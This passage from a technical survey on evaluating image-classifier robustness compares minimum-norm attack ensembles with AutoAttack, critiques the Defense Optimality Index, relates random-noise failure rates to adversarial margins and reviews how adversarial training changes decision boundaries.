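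### Ensembles of minimum-norm attacks

Five small networks are a narrow basis for judging how much this matters. In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues published curves for 30 defended networks, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet, under the ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms. They used 1,000 images for each network and norm.

Their pool contained seven minimum-norm attacks: FMN, DDN, ALMA, σ-zero, two primal-dual attacks and a new version of APGD. Besides its basic run of 1,000 queries, an attack could have nine runs aimed at particular wrong labels and, for most attacks, five random restarts. One attack could therefore use 15,000 queries per picture. A greedy algorithm selected cheaper combinations:

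1. Start with no attacks.
2. Consider giving each possible run more queries, in multiples of 100 and up to 1,000.
3. For each such change, compute the gain in optimality (AttackBench's score), averaged over 17 of the networks, and divide it by the number of added queries.
4. Make the change with the highest result, and repeat until the ensemble reaches its limit or no change helps.

The limits were 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per picture. Each larger ensemble contains the smaller ones, so a user can stop at 4,000 queries and continue later. The other 13 networks served as a test, and the average optimality on them stayed within 0.4 percentage points of the average on the other 17.

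The new attack, APGD_min, finds a margin in one run, whereas bisection around APGD needs many. It keeps APGD's gradient steps and its rule for halving the step size, but gives each image its own radius, which it adjusts much as FMN does. The step size grows and shrinks with the radius. The ensembles for all three norms that APGD_min supports, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞, include it.

An attack that performs well alone doesn't always improve an ensemble. DDN was at the top of AttackBench's ℓ2 rankings, yet none of the three ℓ2 ensembles includes it. The algorithm selects attacks that do well where the others do badly, and DDN presumably finds much the same perturbations as ALMA. In ℓ1, FMN's basic run gets only 100 queries because more steps would rarely improve the combined result.

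### How the ensembles compare with AutoAttack

Each run of AutoAttack gives only one point of the curve, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten perturbation budgets for each network and joined the points with straight lines. The 12,000-query ensembles matched or beat AutoAttack on optimality for all 13 test networks in ℓ1, 12 in ℓ2 and 10 in ℓ∞.

That comparison favours the ensembles. The reference for the score comes from the same pool of attacks as the ensembles and excludes AutoAttack's perturbations. Joining ten points with straight lines can also make AutoAttack look weaker than it is, because the lines lie above a curve that flattens out as it falls.

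Robust accuracy at the usual budgets is a fairer test. The table gives some of the results, using the paper's labels for the networks. Lower robust accuracy means a stronger attack, and AutoAttack's query counts are averages per image.

| Network, norm and ε | AutoAttack | Its queries | 4,000 queries | 8,000 queries | 12,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I3 (ImageNet), ℓ2, 3.0 | 20.3% | 2,204 | 16.8% | 15.7% | 15.5% |
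| I9 (ImageNet), ℓ2, 3.0 | 31.6% | 3,231 | 28.9% | 27.6% | 27.4% |
| C6 (CIFAR-10), ℓ2, 0.5 | 64.2% | 6,338 | 63.4% | 63.0% | 62.7% |
| C10 (CIFAR-10), ℓ1, 12 | 5.3% | 733 | 7.0% | 4.9% | 4.4% |
| C19 (CIFAR-10), ℓ∞, 8/255 | 67.8% | 6,691 | 67.8% | 67.8% | 67.8% |
| I6 (ImageNet), ℓ∞, 4/255 | 32.2% | 3,244 | 33.7% | 33.6% | 33.1% |

On I3, AutoAttack missed perturbations within the ℓ2 budget on at least 48 of the 1,000 pictures. The largest ensemble used more than five times as many queries as AutoAttack, but the smallest found most of the missing failures with less than twice as many, so the extra queries don't fully explain the difference. On the test networks, the 12,000-query ensemble lowered ℓ2 robust accuracy by an average of 2.9 points on ImageNet but only 0.7 on CIFAR-10. Published AutoAttack figures for ImageNet in ℓ2 may therefore be several points too high.

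The largest ensembles were at least as strong as AutoAttack on 29 of the 30 networks in ℓ2, 20 in ℓ1, and 13 in ℓ∞. In ℓ∞, AutoAttack was stronger by an average of 0.2 points on the test networks, so there is little reason to replace it for ℓ∞ at the usual perturbation budget.

AutoAttack also includes Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients. The ensembles contain only gradient-based attacks, and Scionis and colleagues accept that the ensembles can't faithfully evaluate networks with masked gradients or non-differentiable parts. Square Attack gives some protection in those cases. Someone with enough computing time can run both AutoAttack and the ensembles.

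### How much the ranking changes with ε

Scionis and colleagues used AutoAttack to rank the networks at ten perturbation budgets. In ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 networks moved at least five places in the ranking across those budgets. In ℓ∞ on ImageNet, all ten networks moved at least two places.

These counts probably overstate the problem. At very small budgets, the ranking is close to the ranking by clean accuracy. At very large budgets, every network's robust accuracy is near zero, so a few images can move a network several places. Some crossings are substantial, though. At the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5, AutoAttack leaves C19 with 71.1% robust accuracy and C9 with 58.9%, but C9 overtakes C19 at larger budgets. C19's training used only ℓ∞ perturbations, while C9's combined ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations.

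If the curves don't cross, a test with fewer queries may be enough to compare two classifiers. Suppose a new candidate's curve from 4,000 queries already has lower robust accuracy at every ε than an established network's curve from 12,000 queries on the same pictures. More queries can only lower the candidate's curve further, so Scionis and colleagues would reject it without running the rest, which saves two thirds of the queries. Their example is C9 against C6 in ℓ∞. Their conclusion that C9 is less robust at every perturbation size goes a little too far, because C6's curve is also only an upper bound on its robust accuracy, and a better attack might lower it. A proof would need a certified curve for C6 that lies above the attack curve for C9.

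### The Defense Optimality Index

To rank networks without choosing ε, Scionis and colleagues propose the Defense Optimality Index (DOI). For each picture, they take the largest distance that any network in the comparison achieves. These distances describe an imaginary network that is as robust on every picture as the best real one, and its robust accuracy curve is the "defence frontier". The index is

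DOI = (area under the network's robust accuracy curve) / (area under the frontier)

Both areas extend to the ε at which the frontier reaches zero. The area under such a curve equals the average distance, so the index is the network's average distance divided by the frontier's.

Suppose network A has distances 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9 on three pictures and network B has 0.3 on all three. The frontier is 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9. A's average is 0.50, B's is 0.30 and the frontier's is 0.533, so A scores 94% and B 56%. Yet at ε = 0.2, A fails on one picture and B on none. Adding a third network with distances 0.1, 0.1 and 2.4 raises the frontier's average to 1.033 and lowers the scores to 48% and 29%, although A and B haven't changed. The order of A and B can't change, because both their averages are divided by the frontier's average. Ranking networks by DOI is therefore the same as ranking them by average distance.

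The contrast between norms is the most useful result. The table lists the index from the 12,000-query ensembles for five CIFAR-10 networks, with each network's rank among 20 in brackets.

| Network and training norm | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C6, trained in ℓ∞ | 36.0 (13) | 25.5 (14) | 54.2 (16) | 87.7 (1) |
| C11, trained in ℓ2 | 50.1 (5) | 64.1 (2) | 82.0 (1) | 54.5 (12) |
| C8, trained in ℓ1 | 63.4 (3) | 81.9 (1) | 73.9 (3) | 43.3 (16) |
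| C16, trained in ℓ0 | 72.2 (1) | 17.3 (18) | 19.9 (18) | 13.5 (18) |
| C9, trained in ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | 64.6 (2) | 60.0 (3) | 60.4 (7) | 45.6 (15) |

Each network trained in a single norm ranks first in that norm but lower in at least one other. Training C9 in three norms at once makes its results more even across norms, but it doesn't rank first in any of them. A leaderboard that covers only ℓ∞ would put C6 at the top without showing that it ranks in the bottom half in every other norm.

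The contrast is much weaker on ImageNet. Networks I4, I9 and I10 from *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* rank in the top four in every norm, although their training used only ℓ∞. The ten ImageNet networks differ widely in overall robustness, which may hide smaller differences between norms.

The scores barely change between 4,000 and 12,000 queries, and in six of the eight combinations of data set and norm, the classifiers rank in the same order at all three query limits. This comparison tests only whether the same family of attacks gives consistent results. More queries can also raise a classifier's score, even though they can only shrink its distances. C9's ℓ0 score rises from 60.8 to 64.6 because the frontier shrinks faster than C9's distances do.

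### A single number, the whole curve or a fixed budget

Ranking by DOI needs no explicit ε, but it still involves a choice, since it gives equal weight to every perturbation size until the last picture on the frontier fails. In ℓ∞ on ImageNet, I3 has the highest robust accuracy of the ten networks under AutoAttack at 4/255, with 53.9%, against 53.0% for I10 and 51.3% for I4. By DOI, I3 comes fourth with 75.0, behind networks including I10 (82.0) and I4 (79.5). Someone who expects attacks of at most 4/255 has no reason to prefer I4 to I3, whatever its average distance.

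The right-hand end of the curve is also the hardest to interpret, because large changes may alter what a picture shows. Galloway, Golubeva and Taylor (2018) tried to deal with this in *Adversarial Examples as an Input-Fault Tolerance Problem*, an early argument for whole curves. For 1,000 SVHN house numbers, they plotted accuracy against attack strength, along with how many bits of information the predicted digit gives about the true one. One attack aimed to make the classifier label every 0 as a 1, every 1 as a 2, and so on. Accuracy fell to zero, while the information fell at first and then rose to its maximum. They took the rise as a sign that the altered pictures had become genuine examples of the new digits. But the information reaches its maximum whenever each digit always gets its own wrong label, whatever the pictures look like, so the rise shows only that the attack succeeded consistently.

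The median margin avoids most of this, but two classifiers with the same median can have very different curves on either side of it. The clean error, together with ε_10%, ε_50% and ε_90%, describes most curves well enough for a table. When two curves cross, the report should also give the perturbation sizes at which they cross.

There are also good reasons to use a fixed perturbation budget. Croce and colleagues, who run RobustBench, want comparable results that don't take too much computation, with a clearly defined threat. Their leaderboards test each network against the kind of perturbation its designers trained it for. Failure curves are harder to compare when researchers choose their own attacks and pictures. AutoAttack also often needs fewer queries than an ensemble, because it stops working on a picture once an attack succeeds. On the 30 networks above, it averaged between 183 and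 7,566 queries per picture at the customary budgets.

When researchers agree on one budget, others can also try to lower the same robust accuracy. RobustBench lists the lowest robust accuracy found by any evaluation, and it flags a network when Square Attack lowers the result by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks. One flagged network had a published robust accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack reduced it to 18.5%, and it fell to 7.4% when Croce and colleagues ran Square Attack with 30 restarts instead of one. Failure curves do not yet have a comparable record of outside attempts.

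Reporting robust accuracy at a fixed budget is compatible with drawing the failure curve, because it gives one point on that curve. That point may be enough for a leaderboard or for an attacker with a known limit. A claim that one training method is more robust than another requires the whole curve, since the claim may hold at a budget of 8/255 and fail at 4/255.

### What to report

A report should state how many iterations its attacks ran. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) ranks 42 pretrained image encoders by how much their robustness drops when the attack runs for more iterations at the same ε. Networks with similar robust accuracy under a short attack can differ under a longer one, so robust accuracy is hard to interpret without the number of iterations.

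The table is a model for such a report. Its figures are invented, for an imaginary CIFAR-10 network.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Pictures | 1,000 random test pictures, with a published list of identifiers |
| Norm and scale | ℓ2, pixels between 0 and 1, any wrong label counts, no rounding to grey levels |
| Clean error | 11.2%, with these pictures at distance 0 |
| Attacks | DDN, 1,000 iterations; APGD_min, 500 iterations and 5 restarts; AutoAttack at 0.5 |
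| Check without gradients | HopSkipJump on 100 pictures, 20,000 queries each, shorter on none |
| Software | Name and version of each library |
| Unresolved pictures | 6, with no failure found up to 5.0 |
| ε_10% | 0, because the clean error is above 10% |
| ε_25%, with 95% interval | 0.31 (0.26 to 0.35) |
| ε_50%, with 95% interval | 0.74 (0.69 to 0.80) |
| ε_90%, with 95% interval | 1.62 (1.53 to 1.72) |
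| Robust accuracy at ε = 0.5 | 63.1% (60.1% to 66.1%); with AutoAttack alone, 63.4% |
| Certified radii | None, so all the distances are upper bounds |
| Curve | Plot from 0 to 5.0, with a public file of the distance for each picture |

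## Random noise and the noise level for a given failure rate

A failure curve applies when someone is searching for the worst perturbation. Sensor noise and image compression are not chosen to cause errors, so the useful figure for them is how strong the noise must be before the classifier errs with a chosen probability. Let σ be the standard deviation of Gaussian noise added independently to every pixel value. For a single picture, σ_q is the smallest σ at which the classifier mislabels a noisy copy with probability q. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) defines the quantity for any kind of noise, as the smallest scaling that changes the label with at least a given probability.

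### The flat-boundary relation

If the decision boundary near the picture is flat, σ_q follows from the picture's ℓ2 margin, r. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters, because the rest moves the picture parallel to it. That part is a single number with a normal distribution and standard deviation σ, however many pixels there are. The label changes when it exceeds r, so

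failure probability = Φ(−r/σ)

where Φ is the normal distribution function. It follows that σ_q = r / (−Φ⁻¹(q)) and r = −σΦ⁻¹(q), the same arithmetic as in the certificate from randomised smoothing.

| Target failure probability | Noise level σ, as a multiple of the margin |
|---|---|
| 25% | 1.48 |
| 10% | 0.78 |
| 1% | 0.43 |
| 0.1% | 0.32 |
| One in a million | 0.21 |

Halving the noise lowers the failure probability from 1% to nearly one in a million. With two classes and a flat boundary, no noise level raises the failure probability to 50%, because even very strong noise leaves the image on the correct side slightly more than half the time.

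*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with σ = 0.1 and a 1% failure rate. Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, so the boundary is 2.33σ, or 0.23, away. The noise has a typical length of σ√d for an image with d values, which is 5.5 for a CIFAR-10 image and 39 for a 224 by 224 pixel photograph. A typical noisy copy is therefore 24 times as far away as the nearest error on CIFAR-10, and 167 times as far on the larger photograph.

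### Noise failure curves for a test set

In the ten-picture example, the curve depends heavily on what one counts. If the margins are ℓ2 distances to flat boundaries and σ is 0.1, the average failure probability is 15.5%. The picture that the classifier already gets wrong contributes 10 percentage points (if it stays wrong under noise), the picture with a margin of 0.05 contributes 3.1, and the other eight together contribute 2.4. Two pictures therefore account for most of the average, which is a poor guide to how often the classifier fails on the other eight.

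The alternative is to count a picture as failed once its own failure probability reaches a tolerance, say 1%. At σ = 0.1, every picture with a margin up to 0.23 reaches that tolerance, so half the pictures fail. With flat boundaries, the resulting failure curve is the ordinary ℓ2 failure curve with every distance divided by 2.33, and the median noise level is 0.20/2.33, or 0.086.

*Get Global Guarantees* objects to averaging failure rates over test cases because the average may not describe a well-defined event, and argues that finite sampling can't verify a version with a tolerance. Although sampling can't give certainty, it can give a bound with a stated confidence, which is enough for most uses.

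Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, plot what they call robustness curves, a name Göpfert and colleagues had used for the adversarial curve. On 1,000 MNIST digits, they raise the noise level from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, scaled by each input's standard deviation, and fit an S-shaped growth curve. Their vertical axis is the Brier score, the squared gap between the predicted probabilities and the true label. This score gets worse when a network becomes less confident under noise, even if its labels don't change, so σ_q can't be read off the plot.

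### Why random perturbations must be longer

*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) compares the margin with the distance to the boundary along a random direction. When the number of dimensions d is large, a random direction is nearly parallel to a flat boundary. Moving a distance t along it typically brings the picture only about t/√d closer to the boundary, so reaching it takes roughly √d times the margin. For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel, √d is about 388.

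In an intermediate case, an attacker may search freely, but only within a random m-dimensional subspace of the d-dimensional input space. The shortest perturbation that reaches the decision boundary has a component in this subspace about √(m/d) times its full length, so the smallest perturbation available to the attacker is about √(d/m) times the margin. An attacker confined to 1% of the dimensions therefore needs a perturbation only about ten times as long as the margin, and a perturbation of that size may still be invisible.

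Fawzi and colleagues checked this prediction on four networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with 1,000 pictures each and m between d/4 and d/100. The measured distances averaged 1.00 to 1.10 times the predicted ones. This ratio varied most for MNIST at m = d/100, where the subspace has only about eight dimensions and the standard deviation was 0.34. The agreement is close, but they used a search similar to DeepFool for both distances, so errors in the two could partly cancel. They also didn't test a single random direction on ImageNet, where even d/100 is about 1,500 dimensions.

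Their theorem for curved boundaries requires the radius of curvature to be at least 5d/m times the margin, or 500 times when m is d/100. They take the good fit as a sign that real boundaries are nearly flat.

Attackers often control only some of the input. Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues ran PGD on random subsets of m of an image's d pixel values (*How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, 2023). The success rate depended on the budget ε and m only through ε·m/d in ℓ∞, and only through ε·√(m/d) in ℓ2. The ℓ∞ rule follows from the margin formula for a linear classifier, because m random values carry about m/d of the total absolute weight.

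An attacker who controls a tenth of the values therefore needs ten times the ℓ∞ budget, or 3.2 times the ℓ2 budget, for the same success rate. On an ImageNet ResNet-50, the success rate dropped substantially only when the attacker controlled less than about 10% of the values, presumably because the margin is so small that even ten times as much is a small perturbation. Godfrey and colleagues stress that they chose the subspaces at random, and that an attacker who picks a good one can do better.

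### Other kinds of noise

For noise drawn uniformly from an ℓp ball, Franceschi and colleagues show that the noise size for a small failure probability is the ℓp margin times a factor of order

d^(1/p) · ‖w‖_q / ‖w‖_2

where w holds the classifier's weights, or the gradient at the nearest boundary point for a network, and ‖w‖_q is the dual norm from the linear formula. In ℓ2 the factor is √d. In ℓ∞ it is ‖w‖_1/‖w‖_2, which depends on the classifier. If only one pixel value has any weight, the factor is 1 and random noise is about as dangerous as an attack. If the weights point in a random direction, it is about 0.8√d.

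The formula was tested at a failure probability of 1.5%. The one constant in the estimate, 0.72, came from a linear classifier that separated the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. The same constant then gave a good fit for VGG-19, a deep ImageNet network, on 200 pictures. But the VGG-19 plot has a logarithmic axis that covers eight powers of ten, so an error of a factor of two would hardly show.

In their most practical test, they rounded pictures to coarser grey levels. Rounding to steps of size Δ acts roughly like adding uniform noise of up to Δ/2 to each value, and they estimate the tolerable step at 0.81·√d times the ℓ∞ margin. For an ImageNet picture with a margin of a tenth of a grey level, this gives a step of about 32 grey levels, so eight levels per value, or three bits, should be enough to keep the label. Most of the 8,000 pictures they tested kept their label at about three bits, although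 the damage was easy to see.

The prediction was less accurate for noise that affects only nearly white pixels. In pictures with a lot of white, the network tolerated more noise than the upper bound allowed. Franceschi and colleagues point out that white areas are often background, so the assumption of a random boundary direction fails there.

### Do errors in noise explain adversarial examples?

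Ford and colleagues reverse the argument. Ordinary networks misclassify some images with added Gaussian noise, and a flat boundary that produces the same error rate must pass very close to the original image. On this view, small adversarial perturbations can be explained without a strange boundary, and removing them would require removing nearly all errors in noise.

One experiment compared, for each test picture, the noise level that causes 1% errors with the length of the shortest ℓ2 perturbation that PGD found. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, most pictures fell close to the line that a flat decision boundary would produce. An adversarially trained network was farthest from that line, and its nearest errors were farther away than the noise level predicted. The comparison is rough because each plotted point is a median over 50 pictures and PGD did not search beyond a distance of 1.

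Two pictures that they examined in detail show the scatter:

| Picture | σ | Predicted distance | Distance found |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.04 | 0.081 | 0.159 |
| ImageNet, a panda | 0.08 | 0.246 | 0.189 |

The CIFAR-10 prediction doesn't match the stated error rate of 0.21%, for which the formula gives 0.115. An error rate of 2.1% would give 0.081, so the decimal point is probably misplaced. The panda result is harder to explain. Its row concerns one wrong label, "miniature poodle", but an untargeted attack reached another label, "indri", at a distance of only 0.024. If that boundary were flat, noise at σ = 0.08 would push 38% of the copies across it. Either the boundary bends away from the panda or the network misclassifies far more of the noisy copies than the 0.1% it labels "miniature poodle".

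Ford and colleagues also use a theorem that needs no assumption about the boundary. If the classifier misclassifies a fraction μ of the noisy copies, the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ), and only a flat boundary reaches this maximum. At σ = 0.1, a median distance of 0.5 requires an error rate below one in three million. They measured distances close to the maximum on five networks, but PGD can only overestimate these distances, so the true ones may be further below it.

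The theorem applies to noisy copies of a picture and gives no comparable guarantee for the clean picture. On CIFAR-10, with σ = 0.1 and a 1% error rate, the clean picture's margin could in principle be anywhere from almost zero to 5.7. The upper end requires errors to fill the space outside a sphere around the picture. The argument for clean pictures rests on the measured fit.

### When noise finds nothing

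Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, appear to reach the opposite conclusion. For each picture where they could find an adversarial perturbation, they drew 2,000 random perturbations from ℓ2 balls with radii 2, 5 and 10 times its length. A picture counts as failed if any of the 2,000 fooled the network. For the first three data sets, the networks separate two classes at a time and the figures are medians over pairs of classes. The last column shows the result expected for a flat boundary at the attack's distance.

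| Data set | Pictures the attack fooled | Random, 2× | Random, 5× | Random, 10× | Flat boundary, 10× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 53.0% | 0.09% | 13.4% | 57.4% | 99% |
| German traffic signs | 77.0% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.1% | 0.02% |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.0% | 0.17% | 2.6% | 40.6% | 0.003% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 94.2% | | | 2.5% | 0% |

Each random column gives a share of the pictures on which the attack fooled the classifier. On ImageNet, testing 2,000 random perturbations, each ten times as long as the adversarial one, would have found no error on 97.5% of these pictures. Sutton and colleagues prove that, for a flat boundary and a fixed ratio of noise to margin, the chance that random noise causes an error shrinks exponentially as the number of dimensions grows.

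Random noise succeeded far more often than a flat boundary predicts on every dataset except Fashion-MNIST. The most likely reason is that the attack's distances were longer than the true margins. On CIFAR-10, if the true margin were about 0.6 times the attack's distance, half the pictures would fail in 2,000 draws. Boundaries that bend towards the picture could also make noise succeed more often. On Fashion-MNIST, noise caused fewer failures than predicted, which suggests that some boundaries there bend away from the picture.

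The two papers describe the same geometry at different noise levels. On CIFAR-10, noise that causes 1% errors is typically 24 times as long as the margin, which is beyond the range that Sutton and colleagues tried. As Ford and colleagues say, errors in noise are good evidence that an adversarial example is nearby, but a lack of errors is poor evidence that there isn't one. A noise test can therefore expose a weak attack. If 1% of noisy copies fail at σ = 0.1 and the smallest perturbation the attack finds has length 2, the flat-boundary estimate of 0.23 is a reason to distrust the attack. It isn't proof, because the adversarially trained network's measured distances were also larger than the flat-boundary estimate.

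### Estimating very rare failures

Suppose a classifier makes no errors on 1,000 noisy copies of a picture. If its failure probability were 0.3%, the chance of this result would be 0.997^1,000, or about 5%. The test therefore shows, with 95% confidence, only that the failure probability is below about 0.3%. A million copies without an error lower that bound to about three in a million. If the decision boundary is flat, testing a thousand times as many copies raises the lower bound on the picture's distance from it only from 2.7σ to 4.5σ.

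Measuring a small probability takes even more draws. Estimating a probability p to within about 10% by plain sampling requires roughly 100/p draws, or 100 million when p is one in a million.

Webb and colleagues avoid this with adaptive multi-level splitting, which breaks a rare event into a chain of likelier ones:

1. Draw N noisy copies and compute each copy's logit margin.
2. Keep the 10% with the smallest logit margins, and take the largest margin among them as the threshold.
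3. Duplicate the survivors at random until there are N copies again.
4. Move each copy by M small random steps that preserve the noise distribution, rejecting any step that takes its logit margin back above the threshold.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the threshold reaches zero, then multiply the shares kept at each stage.

For a flat boundary at distance 0.5 and σ = 0.1, the true failure probability is Φ(−5), or 2.9 in ten million. The stages would go like this:

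| Stage | Share kept | Distance covered towards the boundary | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.128 | 10⁻¹ |
| 2 | 10% | 0.233 | 10⁻² |
| 3 | 10% | 0.309 | 10⁻³ |
| 4 | 10% | 0.372 | 10⁻⁴ |
| 5 | 10% | 0.426 | 10⁻⁵ |
| 6 | 10% | 0.475 | 10⁻⁶ |
| 7 | 29% | 0.500 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ |

With 10,000 copies and 1,000 steps per stage, splitting takes about 60 million forward passes, compared with 350 million for plain sampling. The advantage grows quickly as failures become rarer, because each tenfold drop in the failure probability adds only one stage to splitting but multiplies the number of plain samples by ten. At a probability of 10⁻¹², splitting takes about 110 million passes and plain sampling about 100 trillion.

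Webb and colleagues first tested the method on a small network that predicts collisions between two cars, using 172 properties, each known to be violated by some input. Splitting found violations of all 172, taking about three seconds per property. Plain sampling with ten billion draws took three minutes per property and missed the eight whose violations were rarest. On small MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, splitting agreed with five billion plain draws wherever failures were common enough for plain sampling to work, though it needed more steps per stage on CIFAR-10. For a CIFAR-100 network with about two million parameters, an estimate took 5 to 15 minutes.

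Splitting can miss adversarial examples. If no failure exists, the thresholds never reach zero, so the user must set a probability below which the search stops and reports zero. Webb and colleagues used e⁻²⁵⁰, about 10⁻¹⁰⁹, in one experiment, and they acknowledge that the search misses adversarial examples in regions rarer than the cutoff. The search can also miss a pocket of errors if the logit margin around it doesn't indicate that errors are near, since the copies close to the pocket may not survive the earlier stages.

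Zhang and colleagues note in their review that later estimators use the network's gradients to move the copies more efficiently. Such methods are hard to check. *SCARCE* (2026) compares a new estimator with a method related to splitting on MNIST, using the failure rate in a million plain random draws per digit as the reference. If the failure probability is one in 100,000, a million draws produce about ten failures. The reference then has a standard error of about 30%, so it is too imprecise to show which method is better for much rarer failures.

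### Probabilistic robustness and the choice of noise

Recent papers mostly report probabilistic robustness, which is one minus the failure probability. *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (2026) applies it to medical images, and *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* trains models to reduce Webb and colleagues' failure probability. Zhang and colleagues compared 229 trained models on seven data sets. In most cases, adversarial training improved robustness to random noise more than methods designed for that purpose, although those methods kept higher clean accuracy. Training for random noise did not generally produce adversarial robustness. The flat-boundary relation explains the first result, because moving the boundary farther away lowers the failure probability at every noise level.

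All these figures depend on the noise distribution, which is often unknown in practice. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) gives two examples, noise that is stronger in dark parts of a picture and motion blur that depends on an object's speed. It proposes a conservative estimate that doesn't require knowing the distribution in advance.

Random noise is a very easy test when its limit is taken from an adversarial budget. Uniform noise of up to 8/255 per value has a standard deviation of 0.018. Carlini and Wagner found a mean ℓ2 margin of 0.17 for an undefended CIFAR-10 network. If the decision boundary is flat, a picture with that margin would fail less than once in 10²⁰ draws, and only pictures with margins below about 0.04 would fail at least 1% of the time. An undefended network can therefore score close to its clean accuracy under this noise, while an attack with the same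 budget fools it on nearly every picture.

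## What training, data and model size do to the margin

An undefended CIFAR-10 network fails under attack because nearly all its margins are smaller than the usual perturbation budgets. Adversarial training increases the margins. The clearest measurement of this increase comes from a study that used the same images, norm and search method on undefended and adversarially trained networks.

### Ordinary and adversarially trained networks

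*The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) compares two ResNet-50 networks for CIFAR-10. One was trained normally and has 95.25% clean accuracy. The other was trained adversarially, with ℓ2 perturbations of up to 0.5, and has 90.83%. The test set was 100 pictures, ten per class, that both networks label correctly. The search for the smallest perturbation uses a penalty method, with a binary search over the penalty constant.

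Their table multiplies each result by the network's clean accuracy. Dividing that out gives the number of pictures, out of 100, with an error within each ℓ2 distance:

| Network | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 46 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Adversarial training | 5 | 12 | 28 | 60 | 97 |

The ordinary network's median margin is between 0.1 and 0.25, and the adversarially trained network's is between 0.5 and 1. Linear interpolation gives medians of about 0.11 and 0.84, or about 0.10 and 0.76 if images misclassified without any perturbation count as zero. Adversarial training therefore increased the median roughly sevenfold. As with any attack, the measured distances are upper bounds. A sample of 100 images gives only a rough median, but sampling error could not plausibly explain a gap this large. Adversarial training increased the measured distances,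 although the paper's abstract can be read as saying that it reduces them.

The gain from adversarial training was smaller on MNIST. With perturbations of ℓ2 length 2, accuracy was 1.77% for the ordinary network and 68.99% for the adversarially trained one, but at length 4 both were below 1%.

The ordinary ImageNet ResNet-18 that Pintor and colleagues attacked with FMN has a median ℓ∞ margin of at most 0.0004. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports an average robust accuracy of 46.69% at 4/255 (0.0157) for the 30 adversarially trained ImageNet networks on RobustBench. A typical one therefore has a median margin a little under 4/255, up to about forty times the ordinary network's bound. This factor is only a rough guide because the two studies used different networks, images and attacks.

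### Fifty directions to the boundary

Paiton and colleagues also looked for errors in other directions. After finding the shortest perturbation for a picture, they searched for the shortest one perpendicular to it, then for the shortest one perpendicular to both, and so on until they had 50.

The distances grow slowly. By the same interpolation, the median length of the tenth perturbation is about 0.17 for the ordinary network and 1.5 for the adversarially trained one. Each is less than twice that network's median margin.

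In a linear classifier with two classes, only movement along w changes the score, so no perturbation perpendicular to w reaches the boundary. With ten classes, there are nine weight differences, one for each rival class, so this search would find at most nine directions (ignoring the pixel range). Finding 50 means that the boundary curves or has many more faces than a linear classifier's.

To see what happens between these directions, Paiton and colleagues drew random mixtures of them and bisected along each to find the boundary. The distance to the boundary mostly changed smoothly, which counts against the idea that adversarial examples are isolated pockets. But the evidence is incomplete because they left out directions in which the boundary lay outside the pixel range, which removed up to 60% of the samples for the ordinary network and up to 40% for the other.

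The result is consistent with the fact that random noise rarely causes errors. Fifty directions are less than 2% of the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 picture, and typically only about 13% of a random perturbation's length lies in the space they span.

Adversarial training also made the boundary flatter. Paiton and colleagues measured its curvature around 50 of the pictures, using versions of the networks with smooth units because curvature is undefined at the kinks of a ReLU. Ordinary networks' boundaries tended to bend away from the picture. Curvature was much stronger in the directions that the attack found than in random ones. A flat boundary can therefore fit well in random subspaces, as Fawzi and colleagues reported, even if the real boundary is curved in the directions an attack would find.

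This need not conflict with the noise experiments of Ford and colleagues, even though an adversarially trained network was the farthest from the flat-boundary prediction there. How far a boundary departs from a flat one depends on its curvature multiplied by the distances involved, and adversarial training increases those distances. Noise also reaches parts of the boundary much farther from the picture than these curvature measurements do.

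Paiton and colleagues conclude that the training method affects distance and curvature much more than the architecture does. They tested only two architectures, ResNet-50 and the larger WideResNet-70-16, which had similar distances with ordinary training. The larger network had longer distances with adversarial training, but its training settings also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

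Higher accuracy can go with a larger or smaller margin, depending on what changed. In *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*, Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026) estimated the size of the decision boundary by sampling random points and counting how many had an error within a small ℓ∞ distance. When they varied the dropout rate, the share of units switched off at random during training, the more accurate convolutional networks had smaller boundaries, so fewer of the sampled points were close to a boundary. Adversarial training, by contrast, increases margins but usually lowers accuracy.

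### Training at one budget and training on the margin itself

Standard adversarial training minimises the average of

max loss(x + δ, y), over all δ with ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε

with the same ε for every picture. If a picture's margin is far below ε, the attack ends up deep inside the wrong class, and lowering the loss there need not move the nearest part of the boundary. If the margin is well above ε, the loss is already small and gives little reason to enlarge the margin further.

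Max-margin adversarial training (MMA), which Ding, Sharma and colleagues published in 2020, uses each picture's own margin instead. It searches for the shortest perturbation δ* that reaches the boundary, then changes the weights to raise the logit margin at x + δ*. If a small change in the weights raises the logit margin there by Δ, the boundary moves away by about

Δ / ‖∇m‖_q

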